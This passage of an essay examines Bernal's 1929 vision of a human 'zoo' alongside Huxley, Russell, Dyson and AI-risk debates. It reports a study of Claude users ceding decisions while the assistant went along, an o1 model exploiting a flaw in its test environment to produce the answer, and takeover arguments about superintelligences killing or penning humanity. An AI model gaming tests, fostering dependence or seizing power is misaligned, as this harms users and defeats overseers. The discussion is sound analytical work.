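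In 1929 Bernal cited Huxley's latest works, together with D. H. Lawrence's, as signs that scientists were losing their sense of purpose and humane people were turning against machines. There seems to be no comparable evidence that Huxley took anything from Bernal for *Brave New World*. Even Russell's influence on the novel is unproved, though the resemblance is much closer. In his *Preface* to Russell's *The Scientific Outlook*, Papineau finds no evidence that Huxley borrowed directly. Russell and Huxley moved in overlapping circles, and Papineau imagines the ideas going round at Bloomsbury dinner parties. In 1949 Russell called the parallels interesting but didn't suggest that his book had influenced Huxley.

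Huxley may also have drawn on an older source, H. G. Wells. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, traces much of what the novel shares with *We*, Yevgeny Zamyatin's earlier novel about a regimented state, to Wells. Because so many people were working on similar ideas, the novel's resemblance to Bernal's work is weak evidence that Bernal influenced Huxley.

Huxley returned to the subject a quarter of a century later in the essays of *Brave New World Revisited* (1958). Seven of its twelve chapters deal with ways of influencing people's minds, including propaganda, salesmanship, brainwashing, drugs and teaching during sleep. He apparently still worried more about manipulation than about comfort.

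### Asking a chatbot what to do

Russell and Huxley describe rulers who deliberately make people content. Bernal's milder suggestion that people might gladly hand over control is easier to check, at least on a small scale. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

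The study treats a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, especially for telling severe cases from moderate ones.

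Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and for handing over moral judgments in about 1 in 2,100. The rate was about 1 in 6,000 for handing over decisions and actions, the type closest to what Bernal had in mind. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

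In the action cases, users typically asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them word for word. A few people who depended heavily on Claude asked it things like whether to shower or eat first. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

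Most of these users asked for the scripts and verdicts they got and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude went along with it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with open regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, kept giving high ratings. The inhabitants of Bernal's zoo would be mistaken about their whole situation, so an observer could learn very little from their saying they were happy with it.

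Nobody in the study had the role of Bernal's ruling powers, but Sharma and colleagues did check whether training might push Claude towards disempowering replies. They tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the scoring didn't steer people towards dependence or protect them from it.

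The study gives Bernal some support, since it found people who hand over personal decisions without any pressure and are pleased at the time. It supports a claim about mankind as a whole much more weakly, because nearly everyone else in the sample used the assistant without giving up anything so serious. The data come from single conversations with one company's product. Users choose whether to leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who left feedback.

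The study's definition also limits what it could show about a society. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowerment in itself, and they allow that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. People who knowingly and gladly left the food supply to experts might therefore not count as disempowered, even if everyone in the world did the same. A public can also lack control without individuals deferring to anyone. In Russell's example, the public has no control over the central banks, although no individual ever asked a banker for advice on how to live.

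## What becomes of the people left on Earth

In the last chapter, Bernal lists five possible fates for old mankind. The split may never happen, in which case humanity advances as a whole. If it does happen, the new beings may drive old mankind to extinction, cut its numbers to a level they can tolerate, leave the Earth to it, or run the Earth as a zoo. He gives no separate probability for any of these and spends only a sentence or two on most of them.

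### Whether there is room for both

Bernal thought people might describe the same events either as a split in humanity or as no split at all. In the first description, the scientists would become a new species and leave humanity behind. In the second, "the humanity that counts" would change all together, leaving behind only "those too stupid or too stubborn to change". The same things happen to those people in both descriptions, but in the second they no longer count as part of humanity, and Bernal then turns immediately to their extinction.

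Bernal says there may not be room for both types of human in the same world, in which case "the old mechanism of extinction" would come into play. He doesn't say what they would compete for, though it probably wouldn't be farmland, since mechanized man eats no ordinary food. His next sentence suggests that the trouble is interference. The better organized beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense", until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. The sentence is alarming, partly because it moves from self-defense to inconvenience, a much weaker reason for reducing a population. Bernal doesn't say how many people would be few enough, or whether the new beings would kill people or limit births. The population authority he has just mentioned would fit limiting births, but the passage doesn't rule out killing.

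If people are already colonizing space while others are changing their bodies, the new beings can leave Earth, which Bernal called "a very convenient solution". Old mankind's survival therefore depends on whether space travel or surgery advances faster, and Bernal admitted he couldn't predict the speed of either. If space travel comes first, the mechanizers can leave before anyone has to fight. Otherwise, altered and unaltered people share one planet, perhaps for generations, while the majority can still strike or revolt.

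Bernal only says that "we may well suppose" people will be settling space by the time mechanization happens. So far he is right in a limited way, since people reached the Moon in 1969 and no surgeon has yet housed a living human brain in a machine. But sending up a few astronauts at a time is far from settling two hundred million mechanizers in space. Leaving would also remove only one of the mechanizers' reasons for reducing the number of people on Earth, not their power to do it.

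Bernal introduces the zoo with the words "in fact", as though it were a fuller description of old mankind's possession of the Earth rather than a separate fate. People living there could not easily tell whether they possessed the planet or were kept in a zoo. They might know that other beings lived in the sky, since Bernal says only that the zoo's inhabitants don't know what they are there for. They would think, perhaps correctly, that the mechanizers had gone away and left them the planet.

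### A tenth or most of humanity

Bernal never says how many people old mankind would include, and his chapters imply different answers. In the last chapter, perhaps a tenth of the world's population separates, which leaves nine-tenths on Earth. But in the chapter on the world, Bernal foresees a time when "the greater portion of human beings" live in globes. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) took this as Bernal's view in *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, a lecture in Bernal's honour at Birkbeck College in London. He said that most of the species would leave the planet, which would make the people left on Earth a small remainder.

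Growth could reconcile the two figures. Two hundred million emigrants would fill about 8,000 globes of 25,000 people each. Bernal expects a globe to reproduce by building another beside it, much as a single-celled animal divides. If Earth's population stayed the same, the colonists would outnumber it after little more than three doublings. But it might change. Bell and Taillandier point out that Haldane expected a smaller and more capable population, whereas Bernal thought new technology would support a much larger one at a higher standard of living.

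Growth doesn't remove the whole problem, because the emigrants in the earlier chapter aren't mechanizers. Bernal says that space navigators would settle first, then scientists, and then anyone "dissatisfied with earthly conditions". Their interests have changed, but their bodies haven't, and he worries about what will happen to their cups of tea without gravity. The last chapter has no obvious place for them. It gives the Earth to old mankind and the heavens to the new beings, and an unaltered person in a globe belongs to neither group. Bernal seems not to have rechecked which groups of people would exist once he combined his separate lines of change.

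The earlier chapter also describes constant traffic between the globes and the Earth, and continuous wireless communication that carries every kind of sense message. This much contact would make it hard to hide the zoo's purpose from the people in it. Somebody would have to stop the traffic or control what travellers said, and Bernal doesn't mention either.

How one judges the arrangement depends partly on how many people left Earth. If most people had emigrated, those still on Earth would mostly have chosen to stay, at least in the first generation. But if only a tenth had gone, a minority would have made a decision that affected everyone while most people carried on with their lives. Several billion people would also be harder for the keepers to ignore than a few million, and so more likely to become the kind of inconvenience that Bernal thought the new beings would act on.

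### Reverence and research

Bernal gives the keepers two conflicting motives, reverence and research. They regard old mankind with "curious reverence", where "curious" probably means odd, though it could mean inquisitive. People usually leave alone what they revere, such as graves or old forests. The keepers' research involves both observation and experiment. Observation also gives them reason not to disturb people, but experiments require them to interfere. To learn how a city copes with famine, they might have to cause one. Bernal says that they manage the zoo intelligently, but he doesn't say whether they manage it kindly.

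It is also unclear what the mechanizers would learn from studying old mankind. Mechanized men start out as ordinary people, so the mechanizers would have plenty of unaltered people of their own to study. Old mankind would be more useful as a control group, since comparison with a population that had never had the surgery would show how the surgery had changed everyone else's minds. This comparison would become more valuable if the mechanizers' own young people came to live very differently from anyone on Earth, and less valuable as the mechanizers ran out of questions.

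Apart from sentiment, the keepers could have a practical reason to look after old mankind, though Bernal doesn't mention it. Earth could supply compound minds with the new members they need. The surgery changes bodies but not heredity, so old mankind would go on having children much like the people who left, including some who would rather do physics than dance. But families would want to know where their cleverest children had gone. If the keepers refused to take them, some of these children would eventually build rockets on Earth, and old mankind would no longer be easy to ignore.

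### Distance as protection

In his lecture, Dyson defended the split as a way of keeping the peace. He said Bernal had recognized that dispersal into space would allow the species to divide without intolerable strife. People who follow different paths can coexist if they are far enough apart that neither group has to convert or defeat the other. In Dyson's summary, those who reject the technological path hold on as best they can to "the ancient folkways of natural living", and he doesn't mention anyone managing or studying them.

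People who want a natural life keep the Earth in Bernal's scheme, but in Dyson's forecast those who want wilderness have to leave, because they have lost it on Earth. Dyson expected the inner solar system to belong to great machines and large bureaucracies, while small communities would live among giant trees on comets, beyond the reach of any government. He estimated that neighbouring comets might be about a light-day apart or less.

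Dyson's argument works well for old mankind's possession of the Earth but badly for the zoo. Zookeepers have to be near enough to watch the inhabitants and intervene, so they are also near enough to trouble them. Bernal's mechanized men make the problem worse because they can see and handle things through distant instruments and could interfere even from far away. Dyson also expected space travel to become reasonably cheap within about fifty years, or by the early 2020s, but mass emigration at a reasonable price still hasn't arrived.

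The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks that expansion into space would make conflict more dangerous. In *Brightening the Skies*, a reply to Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020), Crawford writes that Deudney fears interplanetary wars that could destroy civilization, and totalitarian government both on Earth and in space. Deudney also worries that people could use the technology for steering asteroids as a weapon. Bernal's colonists would have this technology from the beginning, because they build their globes from asteroids. An asteroid of the size they start with, about a hundred yards across, could hit the Earth with the energy of a very large hydrogen bomb. The people left on Earth would have no comparable weapon to use against thousands of scattered globes.

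Crawford takes these risks seriously but thinks institutions could reduce them, starting with a United Nations that has more responsibility for what people do in space. That might help while both sides are human and have something to bargain with, but it would be little use to the inhabitants of a zoo, who don't know they have anything to negotiate about. Together, Dyson and Deudney suggest that distance makes quarrels rarer but leaves one side at the other's mercy if a quarrel breaks out.

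### One part in two billion

Even friendly keepers might eventually want the sunlight. Bernal writes that if people used all the solar energy that reaches the Earth, they would still be wasting all but "one two-billionths" of what the Sun gives out. The figure is easy to check. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, d. The Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, R. Its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

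πR² / 4πd² = ¼ (R/d)²

With R about 6.37 million metres and d about 150 billion metres, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion, so Bernal's rounding was fair.

Bernal uses the number as an argument for leaving, since nearly all the Sun's energy is going to waste. He expects the globes to multiply and to compete more and more for sunlight and for material from asteroids, with some spreading vast, thin wings to catch more light. Later, he thinks, people will no longer be content to live as parasites on the stars and will turn them into "efficient heat engines". He doesn't say whether the Sun would be one of them. If it were, and the collectors lay between the Sun and the Earth, old mankind would lose its daylight. Waste heat from the collectors might still warm the planet, but it would arrive as infra-red, which plants can't grow on.

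Almost a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, used the same fraction to argue that the Earth would not survive the arrival of machines much more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such machines would probably kill everyone, was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who said the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. He imagines the machines building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun. If they left a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth, they would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

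Yudkowsky argues that a low price isn't a reason to buy. He also rejects the hope that people could pay for their sunlight through trade. In his example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The more efficient country needs 26 hours of labour to make its own, and the less efficient one needs 50. If each makes more of what it is comparatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. So trade can help both sides even when one is better at everything. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more from trading with the weaker than from taking its land. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

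In Bernal's scheme, once the scientists no longer need labour from Earth, the people left there have little to offer them except recruits and themselves as research subjects.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would not decide, as Bernal's keepers might, that they already had enough energy. His main reason is that companies profit from AI systems that persist with hard problems, and would replace one that was easily satisfied. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup, started a fresh copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. He also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, to save itself trouble.

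The commercial argument doesn't apply to Bernal's mechanizers, but his scientific state decays unless its power keeps growing, so it has its own reason not to settle for a fraction of the Sun's output. If one colony did settle, others would compete for the rest.

Sparing the Earth might mean giving up even less than Yudkowsky's figure. The keepers could build their shell outside the Earth's orbit, so that old mankind would still have sunlight and the shell could collect the heat that the Earth gives off. But a shell with twice the radius needs four times the area of collectors, so builders short of material would prefer to start closer to the Sun. What they gave up would also change if they wanted the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) describes it as by far the largest nearby store of the mass and energy needed to make computers, since the next star is more than four light-years away.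 Keepers who took the Sun apart would have to provide old mankind with artificial light.

### How little concern would be enough

Yudkowsky accepts that the outcome would be different if the superintelligences cared about people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, far less than the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could easily do it, and the size of the solar system would hardly matter.

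Some of his critics think very slight concern is quite likely. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for human survival would be enough for it to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on wildlife and on showing respect for gods they don't believe in. Christiano also thought that AI systems might spare people as part of a bargain with other powerful beings.

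However, he thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems, in which taking a few extra days to be careful could mean losing. He was also more worried about rapid industrialization wrecking the climate than about a Dyson sphere. This is fairly close to Bernal's view that the danger comes while the two types still have to share a planet.

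At the upper end of Christiano's range, a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight the Earth receives. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of that sunlight, but nearly 500 times the energy eight billion human bodies use. Keepers who would spare only a trillionth of their energy might therefore save the people and not the planet, perhaps by moving them into something like Bernal's globes. If the keepers spread to more than about 450 stars like the Sun, the Earth's sunlight would be less than a trillionth of their energy supply. The people left on Earth would therefore be in most danger early on, when the keepers had only one star.

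Readers on the forum LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky's essay didn't answer Christiano, and several disliked the comparison with Arnault. One said humanity was more like the founder of a small company that had earned $77 a year. Arnault takes over the company and builds it into a business earning billions, and the founder then asks him for the $77 a year as a pension. Most people would find that request much harder to refuse than a stranger's. Another reader compared the Earth to a national park, and a third replied that people put parks on land that isn't worth much. Others defended Yudkowsky by pointing out, fairly, that he was answering only the argument from the size of the solar system.

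Yudkowsky's frequent co-author Nate Soares had already answered the comparison with animals in *But why would the AI kill us?* He agreed that there are still horses because some people like having them around. But he argued that an AI would keep humans for that reason only if it liked having them around more than whatever else it could make from the same material, and he didn't think anyone knew how to make an AI that would. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being 'slightly nice'?*, a later request for a proper debate, described the matter as unresolved.

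Yudkowsky and Soares gave a longer reply in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that a slight preference for preserving people wouldn't be an AI's only preference. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it too. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or steer their development towards something it liked better. Yudkowsky and Soares consider happy humans in a "terrarium" a narrow and unlikely outcome, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely".

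They seem right that an AI could care a little about people without caring in the way people would want. But this is a better argument against a good outcome than against survival. In many of their own examples, people live on under odd or unpleasant management, much as they do in Bernal's zoo. So if Christiano is right about slight concern, something like the zoo becomes more likely, and so do worse versions of it. One LessWrong reader asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, and said extinction might be preferable to finding out.

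Unlike an AI, Bernal's keepers were once ordinary people, with parents and probably friends on Earth, so nobody has to work out how to make them care about the people there. But they might not go on caring through centuries of surgery, shared memories and replaced brain tissue. Bernal had no good grounds for assuming that their reverence would survive all this, because he had called the psychology of fully mechanized beings a mystery.

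### More interesting than rocks

Even without affection for old mankind, its successors might preserve it out of curiosity. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has argued for years that a curious AI would preserve humanity. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes an early version of the argument, in which he calls humanity "much more interesting than not" and the Earth far more interesting than Mars. He expanded on it in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, saying that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity. He argued that destroying people would yield only a few more robots or solar cells, and would lose the information people carry.

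Patel asked whether people were the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that they were more interesting than rocks, and that many copies of the same robot would add little. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and that humans could stay on Earth while the robots took other star systems. This is roughly Bernal's division of the heavens. Musk agreed that robots would do most of the colonizing and said that humans would not control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

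Patel also pointed out that people haven't helped chimpanzees to expand, and Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for them. Musk used the comparison again in an interview with Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a superintelligent AI might have little interest in ruling humans, just as people don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. This is not very reassuring. Hardly anyone has ever wanted to rule chimpanzees, but they are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests.

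Yudkowsky and Soares make two objections to Musk's plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend. As an example, they cite Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The second is that even an AI that valued truth above everything would be deadly, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of finding things out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they add that human curiosity is a set of instincts, shaped by evolution, about what is worth investigating, and that a powerful AI needn't share those instincts.

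The objection about design does not apply to Bernal's keepers, since they are scientists who became curious in the usual way, but the objection about efficiency does. A researcher who values people only as a source of knowledge may prefer fewer of them, under better control, and may keep only the records when the experiment is over. Being interesting to researchers does not guarantee good treatment either, as the use of laboratory rats shows.

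Old mankind might not stay interesting. Musk's argument depends on the AI wanting to see how humanity develops, but Bernal defines old mankind as the part of humanity that doesn't develop. Its people would live comfortably, each generation much like the last, and after a few thousand years a curious observer could probably predict what they would do next.

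## Whether Bernal thought anything was lost

Bernal shared that observer's impatience with people who do not develop. He also respected the humanizers more than some of his phrases suggest, and he admitted that parts of his own forecast repelled him. But he never says that keeping old mankind in a zoo would wrong it. When he asks why the prospect of the zoo is unsatisfying, he blames what people want from the future.

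### Happiness and daring

Bernal judges contentment most plainly in the chapter where he combines his three lines of change. He supposes that mechanized and compound beings will control their feelings and call up whichever mood suits their work. He thinks it would be very dangerous to give present-day people this power, because most of them would probably be content to stay in more or less ecstatic happiness. The man of the future, however, "will probably have discovered that happiness is not an end of life".

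He offers this as a guess and doesn't argue for it, but the end of the chapter suggests that he valued development and daring instead. In his account, people pursue the future they want, reaching it changes them, and they then want something else, so nothing grows stale unless development stops. Bernal doesn't think wisdom will make this safer, because beings who know more and want more will also dare more, at the risk of destroying themselves. He calls such daring "the essential quality of life".

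Old mankind does badly by this standard, since its people take few risks and leave the experimenting to their keepers. But a medieval ploughman who lived much as his grandfather had also does badly by it, and it is hard to believe that his life lacked the essential thing. Bernal may have meant life as a whole and not each person's life, which is probably the better reading, since he has just been writing about dangers to humanity and its successors. That would give somebody a reason to go on experimenting, but imply nothing about how well everyone else lives.

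Bernal's remark that "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end" is similarly unclear. In biological terms, it means only that nothing further will develop from unaltered people. Horseshoe crabs have kept roughly the same form for hundreds of millions of years without apparent harm. But Bernal adds that mechanical man is "more in the true tradition of a further evolution", which suggests that this tradition ought to be continued. His harshest phrase, "the humanity that counts", comes from only one of his two descriptions of the split, one he neither adopts nor rejects. Elsewhere he uses "dehumanization" neutrally, for the process that will reduce the need to produce food.

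Bernal concedes that his whole programme must seem pointless to people in the present. He answers that an educated Athenian might not have thought modern civilization a worthy result of his efforts either. This shows that an earlier age can be wrong to dislike what comes later, but not that it always is. The Athenian would have been wrong to complain that we have no slaves, though one used to voting in the assembly might fairly have asked why modern citizens take so little part in governing themselves.

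The political scientist Charles Rubin finds the same difficulty in Haldane. Haldane thought that biological inventions tend to begin as perversions and end as customs nobody questions, so morality has to keep adjusting to new powers. Rubin (2005), in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, objects that nobody could then say whether a change was an improvement. Haldane never considers that people who reflected on their moral principles might find some of them harder to change. In his story *The Last Judgment*, most of humanity reaches a happy equilibrium that Rubin considers indistinguishable from stagnation, and a small group escapes it by breeding restless, unhappy descendants who can live on Venus. Bernal has much the same two options, and by splitting humanity he gives one to each part.

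### What he granted the humanizers

Bernal's confession of distaste is a smaller concession than it sounds, because he doesn't ask whether the feeling might be justified. It comes in a passage about what might hold mechanization back, where he treats revulsion as a force to be estimated. In the previous chapter he says that the new man must look "strange, monstrous and inhuman" to those who haven't contemplated him before, which implies that the feeling fades with familiarity.

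Bernal concedes more when he credits the humanizers with a "fully-balanced humanity". Earlier in the same chapter, he says applied psychology should aim for a life that balances full adult sexuality with objective activity. The humanizers therefore seem to have reached what he considered mental health. He is much less sure about the mechanizers, who leave. He asks whether they will have emotions at all, and can't say whether the coldness of modern intellectual life is an advance or a "dangerous perversion". He expects their sexual instincts to change beyond recognition, and close contact with other minds to weaken their sense of self. He also expects them to have less and less need to appreciate nature, because they will live in surroundings they have designed. Nearly all the losses he considers fall on the mechanizers, who at least chose to take the risk.

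He also tells each side to accept that its opponent "may be as right as himself", but he limits this concession in the next sentence by saying that the outcome will show which of them was right, though only after their own time. Bernal seems to treat a disagreement about how to live as a bet on who will win. If humanity splits, no outcome can settle the bet, because the humanizers and the mechanizers could both go on for ever, each thinking the other mistaken.

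Bernal's remark that a "curious relic" may be all that survives of the human heritage need not be a sign of regret. He means a relic of organic life in general, not a particular group of people on Earth, and he immediately adds that the new life will keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". If he is right about the spirit, only the material is lost. He then supposes that consciousness itself may vanish as humanity becomes a mass of atoms communicating by radiation, and perhaps finally turns into light. He says only that this "may be an end or a beginning". Since he is neutral even about the end of consciousness, he was unlikely to grieve much over the end of politics on Earth.

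The philosopher John Gray takes this passage as evidence that Gnostic ideas run through modern science. The Gnostics were ancient religious groups who hoped to escape the material world through knowledge. Callahan (2015), in *A Vision of the Future*, quotes Gray's judgment and defends it, arguing that the hope of perfection through knowledge is what makes a view Gnostic. One of Callahan's readers had objected that Bernal was a materialist who was only working out what would follow if progress, including moral progress, continued. The reader is right that much of Bernal's book is conditional, but Bernal makes his claims about happiness and daring in his own voice, and they are not forecasts.

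### "That prospect should please both sides"

Bernal gives his only direct verdict on the zoo right after describing it. He writes that the "prospect should please both sides", because the scientists get further knowledge and experience while the humanists get the good life on Earth, but then he says that "somehow it fails". He doesn't return to the inhabitants at this point, though he has just said that they don't know why they are there.

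Bernal doesn't think anything would be lost in the human zoo. He says the prospect fails because it is a possible and probable solution, and people do not really want the probable. Even the least religious, in his view, keep some hope of a *deus ex machina*, a superhuman event that will bring the universe to perfection or destruction without their help. A well-run planet is a disappointment by comparison. By "fails", he means that the zoo does not appeal to people thinking about the future, not that it would go badly for those inside it.

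Bernal credits these unworldly hopes with having built material civilization, and wonders whether they will continue to do so now that people can begin to foresee the results of their actions. He ends the book by asking whether we will turn away from a future that offends "the very nature of our earliest desires", or whether our new powers will change those desires to serve that future. Bernal thought in Freudian terms throughout the book, and in those terms our earliest desires are those of small children. He doesn't answer his question, but he makes turning away sound like a refusal to grow up.

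This takes Bernal back to his opening distinction between the future of desire and the future of fate. In the first chapter, he hoped that a scientist's desires and the course of events might "grow more and more into harmony". People can bring that about by changing either events or themselves. His closing question is about people changing themselves, and the obvious danger is that this could reconcile them to almost anything.

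At least one newspaper noticed this in 1929. *The Man of the Future*, an article in New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* that December, observed that Bernal could get round his own repulsion only by giving future man "an increasing power to desire his own grim handiwork". It asked whether we want all this more than the old heaven and the old earth. If we don't, it asked, is man the master of his fate, and what use is science if it doesn't help him to be? These are good questions, and Bernal's last page leaves them open. The article is less reliable about what he predicted. It says that humanity gives up God, the soul, the Earth, the body and finally the mind, but it never mentions the split in Bernal's scheme, in which old mankind keeps the Earth, its bodies and even its religions.

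The phrase about pleasing both sides may be a joke. Bernal had a dry manner, and when he says that people are there "merely for the purposes of observation and experiment", he may have chosen "merely" to make the reader wince. He might have thought the objection too obvious to state. But the explanation that follows is earnest and gives a different reason for the failure, and nothing else in the book presents the inhabitants' side.

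Taken literally, the phrase also can't apply to the zoo's inhabitants, because they can't be pleased with an arrangement they don't know about. The humanists who could be pleased are those who hear of the plan beforehand, such as Bernal's readers. The first generation might conceivably agree to it, but they would then have to hide it from their children.

### What he left out

Bernal never says that old mankind would be worse off for losing control of its own affairs. He describes without regret how sovereignty would pass from governments to scientists, and his complaint about the docile society that Russell feared is that unscientific rulers couldn't keep it going. He doesn't even comment on the "appearance of perfect freedom".

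His silence about truth is more surprising. He expects a future in which machinery is "organized not for production but for discovery", and he values the scientists' curiosity enough to imagine a civilization built around it. Yet the people in the zoo must never make the most important discovery open to them, which is that they live in a zoo. A child there with a gift for science would be a problem for the zoo's managers, because the child might find this out.

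He doesn't raise the question of consent either. Ordinary people in his last chapter may be content to leave the machine to others and to let the mechanizers alone, but agreeing to leave someone alone is different from agreeing to take part in their experiments. In 1947, judges who had tried Nazi doctors drew up the Nuremberg Code, which makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Nothing in Bernal's 1968 foreword suggests that the Code made him reconsider the zoo.

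Bernal also gives people no way out. In the last chapter, he no longer offers the globes that were once open to anyone dissatisfied with the Earth, and the keepers could hardly reopen them without telling people what was out there. Philosophers disagree about whether such things are losses to people who never notice them, but Bernal doesn't raise the question.

Bernal could say in his defence that he was writing a forecast and had promised to put wishes aside. This explains some of his silence about whether anything was lost, but he had not really put his values aside, since he told his readers what the essential quality of life is. His temperament may also have contributed. The poet Stephen Spender said that Bernal "simply ignores all subjective questions" and would answer only objective ones, on subjects such as population and education. Young, in *The Relevance of Bernal's Questions*,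 a review of the biography that quotes this remark, warns that Spender was a political opponent and guesses that Bernal may have been declining to answer an attack on his communism.

Young's own criticism is more political. He faults Bernal's generation of left-wing scientists for not questioning the role of expert elites, and thinks they should have asked "Who decides if it's progress?" In the zoo, the keepers decide, and because they also get the knowledge, they have every reason to judge the experiment a success.

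### What he thought later

By 1938 Bernal had a standard that would condemn the zoo, although he didn't apply it. In the essay version of *The Social Function of Science*, he wants science to get rid of hunger, slavery, war and most disease, and says nobody need do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day. The old mankind in the zoo would have all that. But he says removing evils is not enough, and that science should also find "better, more active and harmonious ways of living". He now takes scientific work as the model for all human action. Scientists cooperate, he says, because they understand the common purpose, not because an authority compels them or they blindly follow a leader. The inhabitants of the zoo have no part in the common purpose and don't know what it is.

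This is as close as he comes to valuing what he had left out in 1929. It isn't a retraction, since the essay mentions neither the split nor the zoo. One of his older ideas also survives in it. Bernal complains that science has so far accepted people's crude desires without trying to analyse and refine them, and he wants it to separate the real elements from the "fantastic" ones. Anyone with the authority to do that for a whole population would be close to being a zookeeper. Bernal would answer that everyone will share in science by then, so people will correct their own wishes. That is a decent answer, but only if everyone shares in science before the sorting of wishes begins.

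In his foreword to the second edition, dated November 1968, Bernal says that the "synthetic chapters at the end" need "most alteration and real predictive power". He must mean the last two chapters, which contain his remarks on happiness and daring as well as the zoo. He doesn't say that they are callous, or that he has changed his mind about old mankind. To improve them, he suggests studying animal behaviour, which should help "to deduce the future of mankind from its origins". The rest of the foreword is mostly about discoveries since 1929, such as nuclear fission, the laser and the double helix.

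Dyson misreported this foreword in his 1972 lecture, saying that Bernal had admitted in it that the chapter on the devil was the least satisfactory part of the book. Bernal thought that chapter the most important and objected only to its Freudian language. Dyson may have confused this objection with Bernal's complaint about the closing chapters. The mistake matters here because the chapter on the devil contains nearly everything Bernal says in the humanizers' favour. If Bernal had disowned it, there would be little evidence that he took them seriously.

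Dyson also says that Bernal was crippled and incapacitated in his last years. His situation was then close to that of the physiologist in his own fable, except that no surgeon could offer him a cylinder. Hilary and Steven Rose write that in the 1960s he returned, more poignantly, to the struggle against debility and death. They also find the same unshakeable optimism about science in everything from the 1929 book to a 1964 essay.

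### What his readers thought was missing

Rose and Rose think the body is missing from Bernal's forecast. In their summary, he sees human beings evolving into "nothing other than disembodied intelligences", which they find ironic given how he lived. He once planned a biography of himself in three colours, with red for politics, blue for science and purple for his extensive sexual life. Nobody wrote it, and his executors held back much of the private material for fifty years, so the archive mainly covers his thought and public life. The contrast between his life and his forecast is a good one to draw, but it fits only half of the forecast. Old mankind keeps its bodies permanently, and even the mechanizers have sixty years or more of dancing and love-making before the surgery. Bernal's own life had much in common with the one he gave to the people left on Earth.

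In *Eclipse of Man*, Rubin (2014) argues more broadly that earlier prophets of progress were forebears of transhumanism and that their line of thought ends in human extinction. Bernal is among his subjects, according to the Claremont Review of Books, which quotes Rubin's complaint that transhumanists promise us more of whatever we want, although "people like us are not going to be around to enjoy it". The zoo is an awkward case for this argument, because people like us are still around but don't benefit from the progress. Rubin is more convincing when he says that it may take more imagination to picture a distant future in which human beings have not radically changed. Bernal put far more imagination into the artificial body than into the daily life of old mankind.

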